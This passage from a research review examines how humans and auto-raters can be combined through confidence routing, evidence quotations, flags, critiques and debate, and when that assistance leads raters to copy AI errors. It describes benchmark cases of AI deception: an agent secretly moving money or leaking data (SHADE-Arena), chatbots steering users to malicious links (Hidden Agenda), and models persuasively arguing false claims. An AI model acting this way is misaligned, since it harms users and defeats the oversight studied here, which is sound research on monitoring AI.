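Even perfect raters could not have gained much more at this threshold, where the highest possible accuracy was about 93.5%. The auto-rater made about 236 errors, and only about 111 were among the 280 uncertain sentences. The other 125 or so were in the 1,638 sentences that did not go to people. Sending people those sentences too would have lowered accuracy, because the auto-rater was right on about 92% of them and the human majority on only about 82%.

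### What raters should see

Jain and colleagues then asked whether the auto-rater could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. Its help might easily make their judgments worse, since it was less accurate than they were. But its searches might find useful pages even when it drew the wrong conclusion from them.

The experiment had ten groups of raters. One group worked without help. In the debate condition, raters saw two full fact-checks side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The remaining groups saw different parts of a single fact-check, chosen from those that agreed with the auto-rater's majority verdict. Every assisted rater received warnings that the AI could be wrong.

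The table compares each form of help with no help on the 280 uncertain sentences. "No clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| What raters saw | When the AI verdict was right | When the AI verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better | No clear change |
| Evidence and reasoning, no verdict (two conditions) | Better | No clear change |
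| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Unaided raters were right on 67.3% of these sentences. With search results and selected quotations, they were right on 73.3%, the only significant improvement in overall accuracy. When the auto-rater's verdict was right, the quotations raised human accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, unaided raters scored 61.5% and raters with quotations scored 64.0%, so the raters showed no sign of over-reliance.

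Adding the reasoning and the verdict made the help more persuasive. Raters then scored 86% when the auto-rater was right, but only 69.8% overall. This implies that, despite the warnings, they scored about 45% when it was wrong, far below unaided raters. Jain and colleagues also found under-reliance in every condition, since no group came close to 100% on the sentences the auto-rater got right.

An auto-rater can reach a wrong verdict from accurate evidence. In the watermelon case, it might quote a medical site correctly and still misjudge the sentence. Someone who sees only the quotation can draw the right conclusion, but seeing the verdict too may keep them from thinking any further. Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by the final verdict and didn't check the quotations separately, so their result doesn't show that raters can resist misleading evidence.

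Raters who saw only the search results took the most time, but their accuracy was 68.7%. Raters who saw the quotations the auto-rater selected may have done better because of that selection, although the two groups didn't differ significantly. Raters who saw a debate were the least accurate, at 64.9%, and may have ignored it. The debate display had twice as much text as the next longest display, and the model wasn't trained to argue for both sides, so this was not a strong test of debate.

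The evidence of over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. Raters who saw the verdict with the evidence and reasoning did worse on the auto-rater's mistakes, and chance is a very unlikely explanation (p < 0.001). The overall improvement from quotations has a p-value of 0.023, but it was one of nine comparisons with unaided raters. If none of the nine displays had any effect, at least one comparison would still reach that level very roughly one time in five. Quotations also did significantly better than only two of the other displays, debate and the verdict with its confidence.

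The results were less encouraging when the experiment was repeated with a bonus that doubled raters' hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their verdicts right. Raters who saw quotations scored 72.4% and those without help scored 68.9%. The difference was in the same direction as before but not significant (p = 0.35). With the bonus, unaided raters' accuracy rose from about 61% to 67% on the sentences the auto-rater had got wrong. But raters who saw the auto-rater's full reasoning and verdict still relied on it too much.

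### Where the last two points came from

The ten-group experiment had too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so Jain and colleagues reran the version with quotations and invited everyone who had taken part before. This time, individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences and their majority vote was right on 84.5%, which produced the total of 91.3%.

This is two points higher than the first wave's 89.3%, but more had changed than the quotations. Many raters had probably done the task before, and each sentence had an average of 6.4 ratings instead of 5.5. A later wave gives a fairer comparison because it ran four versions of the task at the same time on all 1,918 sentences, with 3.6 ratings per sentence in each version. It was again open to earlier participants. The last column shows accuracy on the whole set when the human majority decided the 280 uncertain sentences.

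| Raters and assistance | Ratings per sentence | Accuracy with routing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-rater alone | none | 87.7 |
| First wave, unaided | 5.5 | 89.3 |
| Extra wave, quotations | 6.4 | 91.3 |
| Later wave, unaided | 3.6 | 90.3 |
| Later wave, quotations | 3.6 | 90.5 |
| Later wave, reasoning and verdict | 3.6 | 89.3 |
| Later wave, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 3.6 | 88.9 |

In the later wave, quotations added only 0.2 points, or about four sentences in the whole set. In the ten-group experiment, where raters had less practice, quotations raised individual accuracy by six points on 14.6% of the sentences, which would add about 0.9 points overall. Both overall gains are well below the two-point difference between 89.3% and 91.3%, so much of that difference probably came from practice and the larger number of votes.

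Individual unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the whole set. On the uncertain sentences they now scored 74.1%, almost as high as the raters with quotations had scored in the extra wave. The unaided raters may have learned to find good sources themselves, in which case the auto-rater's quotations would save them little effort.

Raters who saw the fullest display, with the reasoning, verdict and confidence, now did significantly worse than unaided raters on the uncertain sentences, getting 70.0% right. The same display had made no clear difference to the overall accuracy of less practised raters. A company that tests an assistant on new raters and then keeps it for years could easily miss that it makes them less accurate once they improve.

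Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to experience with this task and with other teams' fact-checking tasks. But the study didn't assign some people to practise and others not to. The better raters may have been more likely to come back, and some may have met the same sentences before. People could also take part in more than one version of the later wave, so some of the "unaided" raters may have learned from the assistant earlier. The finding that quotations no longer helped is therefore more certain than the reason for it.

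Routing still helped. All four groups were more accurate than the auto-rater on the uncertain sentences, and every combination in the table scored above 87.7%. Without routing, assisted raters did better than unaided ones but never outperformed the auto-rater.

### The threshold, the labels and the unseen errors

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, and they did not test it on a separate set. They acknowledge this as a key limitation. The 89.3% figure is therefore probably a little too high, and the p-value of 0.012 is not adjusted for the other thresholds they could have chosen.

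The gain is unlikely to be just a lucky choice of threshold, because a range of thresholds beat the auto-rater, though this evidence is limited because neighbouring thresholds send people mostly the same sentences. The later wave is stronger evidence because it used new human ratings. With the threshold still at 0.62, unaided raters brought accuracy to 90.3%. The best threshold for their majority vote was 0.7, as one would expect when better raters can usefully take on more sentences, but it raised accuracy by only another 0.1 points. Both waves used the same sentences and auto-rater verdicts, so it is unknown how well the rule would work on new sentences.

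The golden labels are another possible weakness, because people produced them. If a golden label is wrong and the crowd raters made the same mistake while the auto-rater was right, correcting the label would reduce the people's lead by two sentences. Their lead in the first wave was only about 30 sentences, so 15 such labels, about 5% of the 280, would eliminate it. The practised raters led by about 50, so eliminating their lead would take 25. Wrong labels could also favour the auto-rater, and Jain and colleagues found the labels very accurate when they reviewed some by hand. But the uncertain sentences are probably where even trained people make the most mistakes and where a few wrong labels would matter most.

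The study probably underestimates how well people can do because it used crowd raters. The trained fact-checkers who wrote the golden labels would presumably have done better on the 280 sentences, and by the formula above, each additional ten points of human accuracy on those sentences would raise overall accuracy by about 1.5 points. No group of raters would have caught the 125 or so errors that the auto-rater made with higher confidence, because those sentences were never sent to people. The auto-rater may repeat some of these errors in nearly every run. A team that routes sentences by confidence would also need to check a random sample of the high-confidence verdicts, at least to estimate how many are wrong.

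The study covers only one task, which was easier than real fact-checking because raters judged single sentences rather than whole answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) has since examined the question for other kinds of judgement.

### A routing rule fixed in advance

A separate experiment avoids the problem of choosing the rule after seeing the results. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had participants classify statements from a public database as true or false. The AI, GPT-4o, gave a probability that each statement was true.

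The three economists registered their plans in advance and worked in two stages. In the first, they showed people the AI's probability and measured how often those people were right at each probability level. The AI then decides at the levels where it would be right more often than those people, and people decide at the others. This gives the routing rule without testing dozens of thresholds.

In the second stage, they tested this rule and four other policies on new decisions. The predicted accuracy of all five was within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones along with the AI's probability. This was significantly more accurate than the AI alone. Routing therefore also worked on data collected after the researchers had fixed the rule.

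In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, showing people the AI's probability helped when they had to decide every case, but made no detectable difference once the confident cases were automated. This fits the DeepMind results, in which assistance improved human accuracy on the full set but added little to routing in the later wave. An assistant is most useful where it is confident and right, and with routing, people no longer decide most of those cases. The experiment showed people only a probability, so it doesn't test whether quotations help.

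Their participants also relied too little on the AI's confident predictions, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement. This problem can occur alongside the over-reliance in the DeepMind study. A rater may overrule a confident auto-rater that is almost certainly right, and on another sentence accept a doubtful verdict because the reasoning sounds good. With routing, raters at least no longer decide the cases where the auto-rater is confident.

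Both experiments used auto-raters that are now old. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best rule would still send people a substantial share of the statements, though a much smaller one than before, but the gain over letting the AI decide everything would be negligible. They calculated this from the new model's probabilities and the earlier human results, without a new experiment. The calculation assumes that people would do as well on the statements GPT-5.6 Sol is uncertain about as they did on those GPT-4o was uncertain about. If the new model's uncertain statements are also harder for people, the gain would be even smaller.

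## Does the gain carry over to other kinds of judgement?

The gain mostly doesn't carry over. Two studies from 2026 tried routing and AI assistance on reasoning puzzles, long stories, cultural knowledge, deception and unsafe actions, and found little or no gain over the better of the human and the AI. People were often right where the AI was wrong, but no rule reliably identified those items in advance. The main exception was factual questions that anyone can look up, which resemble the fact-checking task where routing had gained 1.6 points. Rishub Jain, the first author of the fact-checking study, also led these two studies.

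In many of the tasks, people and the AI answered a question themselves instead of grading another model's answer. The tasks on deception and unsafe actions are closer to an auto-rater's usual work.

### People against GPT-5-mini

Xu and colleagues took 1,886 items from nine existing benchmarks. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered each item 20 times, and its most frequent answer counted as its verdict. The human verdict was the majority vote of three people from Prolific, who could search the web and consult other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. "Unaided" here therefore means only that the researchers gave them no help.

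The researchers dropped one benchmark because GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of its items right, which left people almost nothing to correct. They used 40% of the remaining items to calibrate the confidence scores and set the routing thresholds, and used the other 952 to measure the results. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on those 952.

| Benchmark | Task | Items | People | AI | Perfect router |
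|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | Factual questions that need a search | 180 | 69.4 | 86.7 | 92.8 |
| QuALITY | Questions about long stories | 180 | 61.1 | 80.6 | 89.4 |
| BIG-Bench | Difficult reasoning puzzles | 232 | 29.7 | 61.6 | 68.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 88 | 44.3 | 68.2 | 78.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 88 | 12.5 | 19.3 | 25.0 |
| Hidden Agenda | Is a chatbot manipulating its user? | 60 | 83.3 | 81.7 | 93.3 |
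| SHADE-Arena | Is an AI agent secretly doing harm? | 64 | 42.2 | 57.8 | 79.7 |
| Web of Lies | Is a chatbot defending a falsehood? | 60 | 73.3 | 81.7 | 93.3 |
| All | | 952 | 49.9 | 68.9 | 77.8 |

The AI leads by 19 points partly because the researchers looked for benchmarks on which AI clearly beats lay people. Even so, people were right and the AI wrong on 85 items (8.9%), where people could have corrected the AI.

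The best real router scored 69.3%, which is only about four more correct verdicts than the AI gave alone. It sent people 9 of the 85 items that they got right and the AI got wrong, so it must also have replaced about five correct AI verdicts with wrong human ones.

A gain of four items out of 952 could easily be luck, and Xu and colleagues warn that their study was too small to detect such a gain. They estimate its statistical power at 5.4%, so if the true gain were 0.4 points, a study like this would find it significant about one time in twenty. A test at the usual 5% level gives a false positive about that often when there is no gain. Xu and colleagues had planned for an effect like the one in the fact-checking study, and detecting that would have required about 1,500 test items.

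### Why the router missed the useful items

The AI's confidence was lowest on the items that people got wrong too:

| Who was right | Items | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 0.81 |
| Only the AI | 266 | 0.77 |
| Only people | 85 | 0.65 |
| Neither | 211 | 0.52 |

A router that sends people the items the AI is least confident about therefore starts with many that nobody can answer. To reach most of the items worth sending, it would need a threshold so high that it also sent people many items the AI had right. Even with a threshold chosen after seeing the test results, the researchers would have reached only 69.5%.

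In the fact-checking study, people beat the auto-rater by about 11 points on the sentences where it was unsure. People had no such advantage in the study by Xu and colleagues, which picked out the items on which GPT-5-mini was least confident within each benchmark. On the 122 of these in the test set, the human majority was right 35.2% of the time and the AI 37.7%, so sending all of them to people would have made the results slightly worse.

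The deception benchmarks supplied 28 of the 85 items that only people got right, which looks more promising but is close to what guessing would produce. The questions are yes-or-no, and GPT-5-mini got 49 of them wrong, so coin flips would have been right on about 24 or 25 of those. On SHADE-Arena, where the opportunity was largest at 21.9 points, coin flips would have provided about 21 points.

There are some signs of real human skill. In Hidden Agenda, people caught chatbots that steered the conversation towards getting someone's email address, while the AI was better at spotting suspicious links. In FACTS Search, all 12 questions that only people got right needed a single look-up, such as finding the oldest film produced by Catherine Deneuve. The AI did better on questions that required finding several facts in sequence. Xu and colleagues suggest using such patterns to decide which items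 go to people and which to the AI, though they found the patterns by reading small numbers of items afterwards.

### Showing people the likeliest answers

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of assistance on the low-confidence items. In top-2 assistance, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Majority-vote accuracy rose only from 35.2% to 38.5%, which was one more item correct than the AI.

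Most of the improvement came from items the AI got right, where individual accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On items it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. But people did no worse on the cases the AI got wrong than they had without help, so the evidence for harm is weak. The results show that people found the suggestions much more useful when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

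### Splitting a question into subtasks

In subtask delegation, GPT-5-mini breaks a question into smaller ones, answers each one, and gives its confidence in each answer. People answer the subtasks where its confidence is below 0.8 and may change its answers to the others. The model then combines everything into a final answer. On average, it produced about nine subtasks per question and left two to people.

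The table gives the number of correct verdicts on the 122 low-confidence test items, using the human majority.

| Benchmark | Items | People unaided | With subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| QuALITY | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| BIG-Bench | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Three deception benchmarks | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
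| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

The method suits questions that can be split into separate look-ups. A FACTS question might ask for a politician who took up a post in the year when two other events happened. Each fact can be its own subtask, and people answered nearly half of the FACTS subtasks. But on QuALITY, the model left only 0.5% of the subtasks to people. Their accuracy rose to exactly the AI's level, so the improvement probably came from the AI's work rather than from a division of labour.

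On GPQA, the model sometimes answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence and still reached a wrong final answer. People had no role in those cases. The problems also required several kinds of expert knowledge at once, and splitting them into subtasks didn't supply that knowledge.

When the model broke down deception-detection tasks, its subtasks left out the question of whether the AI was being deceptive. In one Hidden Agenda transcript, an AI tutor tries to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model produced ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, and none asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In a SHADE-Arena transcript, an agent secretly moves money to an unauthorised account, but the 14 subtasks were about spreadsheet columns and payment checks.

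All 17 final verdicts on deception were wrong. Random yes-or-no answers would have got about half of them right, so many of the final answers probably didn't address the question. This is a fault in how the model split the task, and a better prompt might fix it. Each benchmark has too few cases to show much more than these broad patterns.

### A larger test on safety tasks

In a follow-up study, Shi and colleagues used 3,957 items from eight datasets, most of them chosen to resemble the work of supervising AI. Raters decided, for example, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred. The two AI models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, a faster and cheaper Google model. The 416 people recruited from Prolific gave 35,613 judgements, and the most frequent of three answers counted as the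 human verdict.

People were right on 62.5% of the items and Sonnet on 65.3%. Only people were right on 12.7%, and only Sonnet on 15.5%. A router that always chose the right answer when either had it would therefore have scored 78.0%. In the comparison with Gemini, only people were right on 13.2% of the items, and only Gemini on 14.2%.

A developer can't use these figures to estimate how often people would correct an auto-rater in ordinary use, because the researchers reviewed more than forty benchmarks and kept only those on which a screening model scored below 70%. They rejected one set of hidden software flaws because the model already found 95.8% of them, which left at most about 4% for people to find.

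A second AI model would have added less than people did. Errors correlated at 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini but only 0.41 between people and a model. On the test items, a perfect router would have scored 74.9% choosing between the two models, and 78.1% to 79.1% choosing between one model and people. People were less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

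Some of this advantage may again be luck. On the dataset about users' preferences, Sonnet was right 53.4% of the time and people 46.1%. A perfect router between them would have scored 70.4%, which is less than the roughly 77% it would have scored choosing between Sonnet and a coin flip. Guessing is a much less likely explanation on FACTS, where raters had to name the answer and people were right on about half of the items Sonnet got wrong.

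Some of the other human corrections reflect people being stricter than Sonnet. Among tasks for the household robot with specified objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet correctly accepted, while Sonnet refused only one safe task that people accepted. A stricter prompt might lead Sonnet to refuse some of the same unsafe tasks without human raters.

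Sonnet's errors on the cultural-knowledge questions may be similarly easy to fix. Each question has four statements to mark true or false, and nearly always exactly one is true. In disagreements where one side was right, people were right in 96 of 119 cases when Sonnet marked several statements as true, and Sonnet was right in 133 of 153 when it marked exactly one. Telling the model to expect a single true statement might remove many of its errors.

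### Assistance made people repeat the AI's mistakes

Shi and colleagues tested improved versions of both kinds of assistance. Raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without confidence scores, so that the model's top answer wouldn't stand out. For the subtask method, Gemini had to explain how each subtask related to the original question.

Overall human accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. With Sonnet's candidates, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the items Sonnet got right but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items it got wrong. With Gemini's subtasks, accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the items Gemini got right but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items it got wrong. The loss on Sonnet's mistakes reduces the opportunity from 12.7% to about 7%.

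In one conversation, a user asked which statement about eating disorders applied to "my demographic trend", and a chatbot gave an answer that assumed the user was male. When it was then asked directly about the user's gender, it said it had no information. The golden label was "deceptive", and all three unaided raters agreed. The three assisted raters saw two candidate answers, one saying that the chatbot was truthful and one pointing out its earlier assumption. Two of them chose the answer that said it was truthful.

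This was typical. When Sonnet's favourite was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who chose one of the candidates picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception dataset and 16% on the preference dataset. They couldn't see which candidate Sonnet favoured, so they were presumably following its explanations.

The new subtask method no longer dropped the question on deception. On SHADE-Arena, the human majority scored 71.7% with it, compared with about 61% without help. But Gemini alone also scored 71.7%, and raters often had little to do except review its answers. On the cultural-knowledge questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks.

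The candidate answers reduced human accuracy most on FACTS, by 26.3 points. The assistant had no web search on FACTS, and one with search might have done much better. Differences between the groups of raters may also explain some of these changes, because the raters may not have been randomly assigned. But the drop in accuracy where the AI was wrong is large, and it appeared with both methods.

### Calibrated confidence can be useless for routing

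Routing needs discrimination, which means that an auto-rater's confidence is lower on its wrong verdicts than on its right ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. An auto-rater that is right on 65 of 100 items and reports 65% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which 35 verdicts are wrong. Another that reports 99% confidence on its right verdicts and 95% on its wrong ones is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 97% would find every mistake.

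Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5. In Shi and colleagues' study, Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73 and Gemini's scored 0.68. Agreement among the human raters scored only 0.64, so the router had even less information about when to trust people.

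Calibration methods rescale the confidence scores but mostly keep their order, so they can't make the scores much better at separating correct judgements from incorrect ones. Pooling several tasks can also make these methods look better than they are, because scores that are too high on one task and too low on another can average out. After rescaling, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 to 0.09 on the pooled data, but 0.14 to 0.18 within individual datasets.

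Some routers sent people few or no items. With Gemini, one rule fitted on the training items always chose the AI, so it missed all 418 test items that people got right and the AI got wrong. Another sent people only 54 of 3,163 items. Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini route questions by their content, using the patterns of human strength from Xu and colleagues' study. This routing did no better than the AI alone, so those patterns apparently didn't carry over to the new tasks.

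Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-model pairing. Even the best routing policy for each combination scored, on average, 0.3 points below people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. This is a demanding comparison, because a team without golden labels wouldn't know which was better on a given dataset.

One simple rule did slightly better than always using Sonnet, raising accuracy on all test items from 67.0% to 67.9%. The rule compared how much the three unaided people agreed with each other and how much Sonnet's five answers did, then chose the side with more agreement. The 95% interval for this gain excludes zero, but it doesn't account for the other rules the researchers tried. On FACTS alone, the gain over Sonnet was 4.6 points.

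### Confidence on deception tasks

The problem was worst on deception. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of computing or rescaling GPT-5-mini's confidence, and none had an AUROC above about 0.52 on the three deception benchmarks. On their full benchmark, the best reached 0.81. That figure may be inflated, because a confidence score can get a high AUROC on pooled data just by being lower on difficult benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam.

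Agreement among repeated answers was little help in detecting errors either. Shi and colleagues tested it with Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, on the SHADE-Arena items from the earlier study. The model gave the same answer all five times on 62% of the items, and agreement had an AUROC of only 0.56. A version they trained to predict its own errors reached 0.67, which still leaves many errors undetected.

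Faulty labels may partly explain the poor results. Xu and colleagues labelled a SHADE-Arena transcript as deceptive if the agent succeeded at its secret task, and as harmless if it completed only its official one. An agent that tried to leak data and failed would therefore count as harmless, and a rater who noticed the attempt would be marked wrong. Shi and colleagues found a transcript where the AI's verdict was counted as an error even though the transcript contained the data leak the AI had described. Some of the AI's confident verdicts that were marked wrong may therefore have been correct, and so may some of the human raters' verdicts. The near-chance result in the first study is also less certain than it appears, because SHADE-Arena was the main reason for it.

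### Why fact-checking went better

The most important difference is probably how well people did on the items where the AI was unsure. Jain and colleagues asked people to check single sentences, which they could often do with a web search. A search is little help to a lay person with a chemistry problem or a logic puzzle. Experts might have done much better on those, but neither of the later studies recruited any.

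The auto-rater's confidence was also more useful in fact-checking, where it came from many runs of a model trained for that one task. The later studies used general models on many tasks, and Shi and colleagues took only five answers per item. Shi and colleagues also had three human ratings per item, compared with about 5.5 in the fact-checking study, so their majority votes were probably less accurate.

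The form of assistance also differed. The fact-checking raters did best with quotations from the web and no AI verdict. In the later studies, people were mainly shown the model's own answers, which helps explain why they adopted its errors. But the difference in assistance can't explain why routing cases to unaided people helped so little.

Unlike the later studies, the fact-checking study did not test its threshold on separate items, which probably inflated its result slightly. In Xu and colleagues' data, choosing the threshold after seeing the results would have added only 0.2 points.

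No experiment has varied these differences one at a time. The FACTS results are the best available clue, because they come from lay raters with only three votes per question. On FACTS, routing gained 1.6 points with GPT-5-mini and 4.6 with Sonnet, which was about as accurate as people. With Gemini, which was nearly nine points more accurate than people, the simple rule that worked for Sonnet gained only 0.4 points.

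## Which kinds of assistance help raters catch errors, and which make them copy the AI?

Raters catch more errors when the assistant gives them something they can check quickly, such as a quotation or the exact scene where a product looks wrong. They are more likely to copy the AI when it gives them a verdict with a persuasive argument, because agreeing is much easier than checking. Critiques and debates can have either effect, depending largely on whether the rater can test the AI's claims.

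The table orders the common kinds of assistance by how much of the judgement they take over, starting with the least.

| Assistance | What the rater still has to do | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved evidence | Read it and draw a conclusion | The AI selects the wrong evidence |
| Flagged passages | Confirm each flag and look for other errors | The rater accepts false flags or overlooks unflagged errors |
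| Critiques | Check each objection | The rater accepts invented problems |
| Opposing arguments | Decide which side is right | The rater can't tell a true argument from a clever one |
| Verdict with reasons | Agree or disagree | The rater copies the verdict |

### Why raters follow a wrong verdict

Checking takes effort, and if the AI is right nine times out of ten, a rater who checks every answer will usually reach the same judgment as if she had simply agreed. Some checks are also too hard. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that comparing two entries in a conference schedule is easy, while verifying a long proof in one pass may take more attention, knowledge or time than a reviewer has.

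A fluent explanation also looks like evidence, even though a model can write one for a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues (2024) in which a language model's explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on explanations by Bansal and colleagues (2021) as evidence that people and AI together don't reliably beat the better of the two.

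*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) measured how a one-sided argument affects people's confidence. In one condition, called consultancy, 80 people chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. They then questioned Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers had told to defend one of the statements, whether or not it was true. People's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, but their accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

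Finally, seeing the AI's verdict anchors raters. They start from its answer and look for a reason to reject it, and often don't find one. For example, freelancers in a study by Recchia and colleagues became more confident in wrong answers because their research turned up nothing against those answers.

Making raters commit to their own answer before they see the AI's can reduce anchoring. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a group of methods that make people think before they can accept a recommendation. Zhang and colleagues report that Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did.

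Answering first isn't enough to prevent over-reliance, though. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers did so and were still no more accurate than GPT-4, and the 80 people who questioned Claude had also answered first. Neither study included a group that skipped this step, so over-reliance might have been worse without it. A first answer is still useful because it shows who changed their mind and in which direction, and a team can count it as an independent vote.

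### Evidence and flags

Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study is still the best example of assistance with retrieved evidence. Quotations from the web made new raters more accurate without any sign of over-reliance, though practised raters gained almost nothing. Raters who are given quotations draw their own conclusions, but they depend on whoever selects the quotations. Zhang and colleagues report that when people in a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues judged a single adviser's case, they made many of their errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

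A flag goes further than a quotation by showing the rater that something is wrong and where. Agarwaal and colleagues at the advertising company Anoki studied flags on AI-generated video ads for online shops. An auto-rater compares every scene with the product's catalogue photos and flags errors such as garbled text on a label. Reviewers give each finding a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and a thumbs up copies it into their own answer.

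Five of the company's reviewers went through 120 ads, containing 562 scenes, and accepted 75% of the auto-rater's findings about the product. But on a separate set of 120 scenes, labelled by people who hadn't seen the auto-rater's output, only 26 of its 56 flags were right (a precision of 0.46). The reviewers seem to have accepted many false findings.

Agarwaal and colleagues explain that the two figures need not conflict, because a flag is more likely to be right when defects are more common. On the separate set, the auto-rater flagged 26 of the 29 defective scenes (90%) and 30 of the 91 clean ones (33%). Suppose these rates stay the same while the share of defective scenes changes:

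| Defective scenes per 100 | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (as on the separate set) | 22 | 25 | 0.46 |
| 65 (hypothetical) | 58 | 12 | 0.83 |

The auto-rater flagged 47% of scenes in the separate set and 70% in the reviewed ads. The higher rate would be expected if about 65% of the scenes in those ads were defective, and accepting 75% of the findings would then be slightly too cautious. But the auto-rater may have raised more false alarms on these products. Nobody labelled the reviewed ads without seeing the findings, so Agarwaal and colleagues can't tell how much of the acceptance was over-trust.

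Two reviewers went through 60 of the ads with the findings hidden. On average, they marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes, while a majority of the original reviewers had done so in 58%. One of the two had reviewed the same ads two weeks earlier with the findings on screen, and that reviewer's rate fell from 57% to 19%. If only 26% of the scenes were defective, and the auto-rater flagged about 70% of all scenes, as it did in the full set, at most 37% of its flags could have been right.

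So either the reviewers missed many defects when they didn't have the findings, or they accepted many false findings when they did, and probably both. They didn't accept everything, since they rejected 153 of 187 findings about pronunciation. They accepted 90% of the findings about garbled text on the product, which is easy to see, but only 61% of those about the product's shape, colour, logo or markings.

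The reviewer who saw the ads both ways also seems to have become tired or bored. With the findings hidden, the share of scenes this person marked fell from 25% in the first 20 ads to 12% in the last 20, and the typical review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings on screen, the share stayed between 50% and 61%. This suggests that the findings helped keep the reviewer's attention, but copying a consistent auto-rater would produce the same pattern.

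Flags help less with errors the auto-rater misses. On scenes that several people reviewed, 26 of the 29 unflagged product problems were marked by only one person, compared with 30 of the 260 flagged ones. The company therefore makes reviewers answer every question about an ad, even where the auto-rater found nothing. If it had skipped the script question whenever the auto-rater found no script problem, reviewers would not have been asked it in 60 of the 88 reviews that reported one.

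### Critiques

A critique gives the rater the location of a suspected error and an argument that it is one. This can save a lot of work when the argument is easy to test, for example when the critique includes an input that makes a program fail. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, critiques helped people find hidden flaws, but a critic can also report problems that don't exist, as CriticGPT did.

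A rater who sees only criticism hears one side of the case. Debate adds the other.

### Debate with human judges

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, who picks one answer. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. If one debater claims that swallowed watermelon seeds sprout in the stomach, the other needs only one fact to refute it, such as the effect of stomach acid.

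Early results on debate were mixed. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer questions about long stories they had no time to read. Michael and colleagues (2023) let debaters read a story that the judges couldn't, and found that people judged more accurately after a debate than after consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from human judges and found that debate helped them substantially. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from the debaters' quotations rather than from the contest between them.

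Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. The judges were not allowed to look anything up. One debate was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned them and so held back an existing market. The false one was that the country had only funded exploratory research and then given up. The debater on the false side argued that a country can't ban something that doesn't exist.

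Of 92 people, 38 (41.3%) chose the true statement before the debate and 53 (57.6%) chose it afterwards. Nineteen switched from the false statement to the true one and four switched the other way, so random changes of mind are unlikely to explain the gain.

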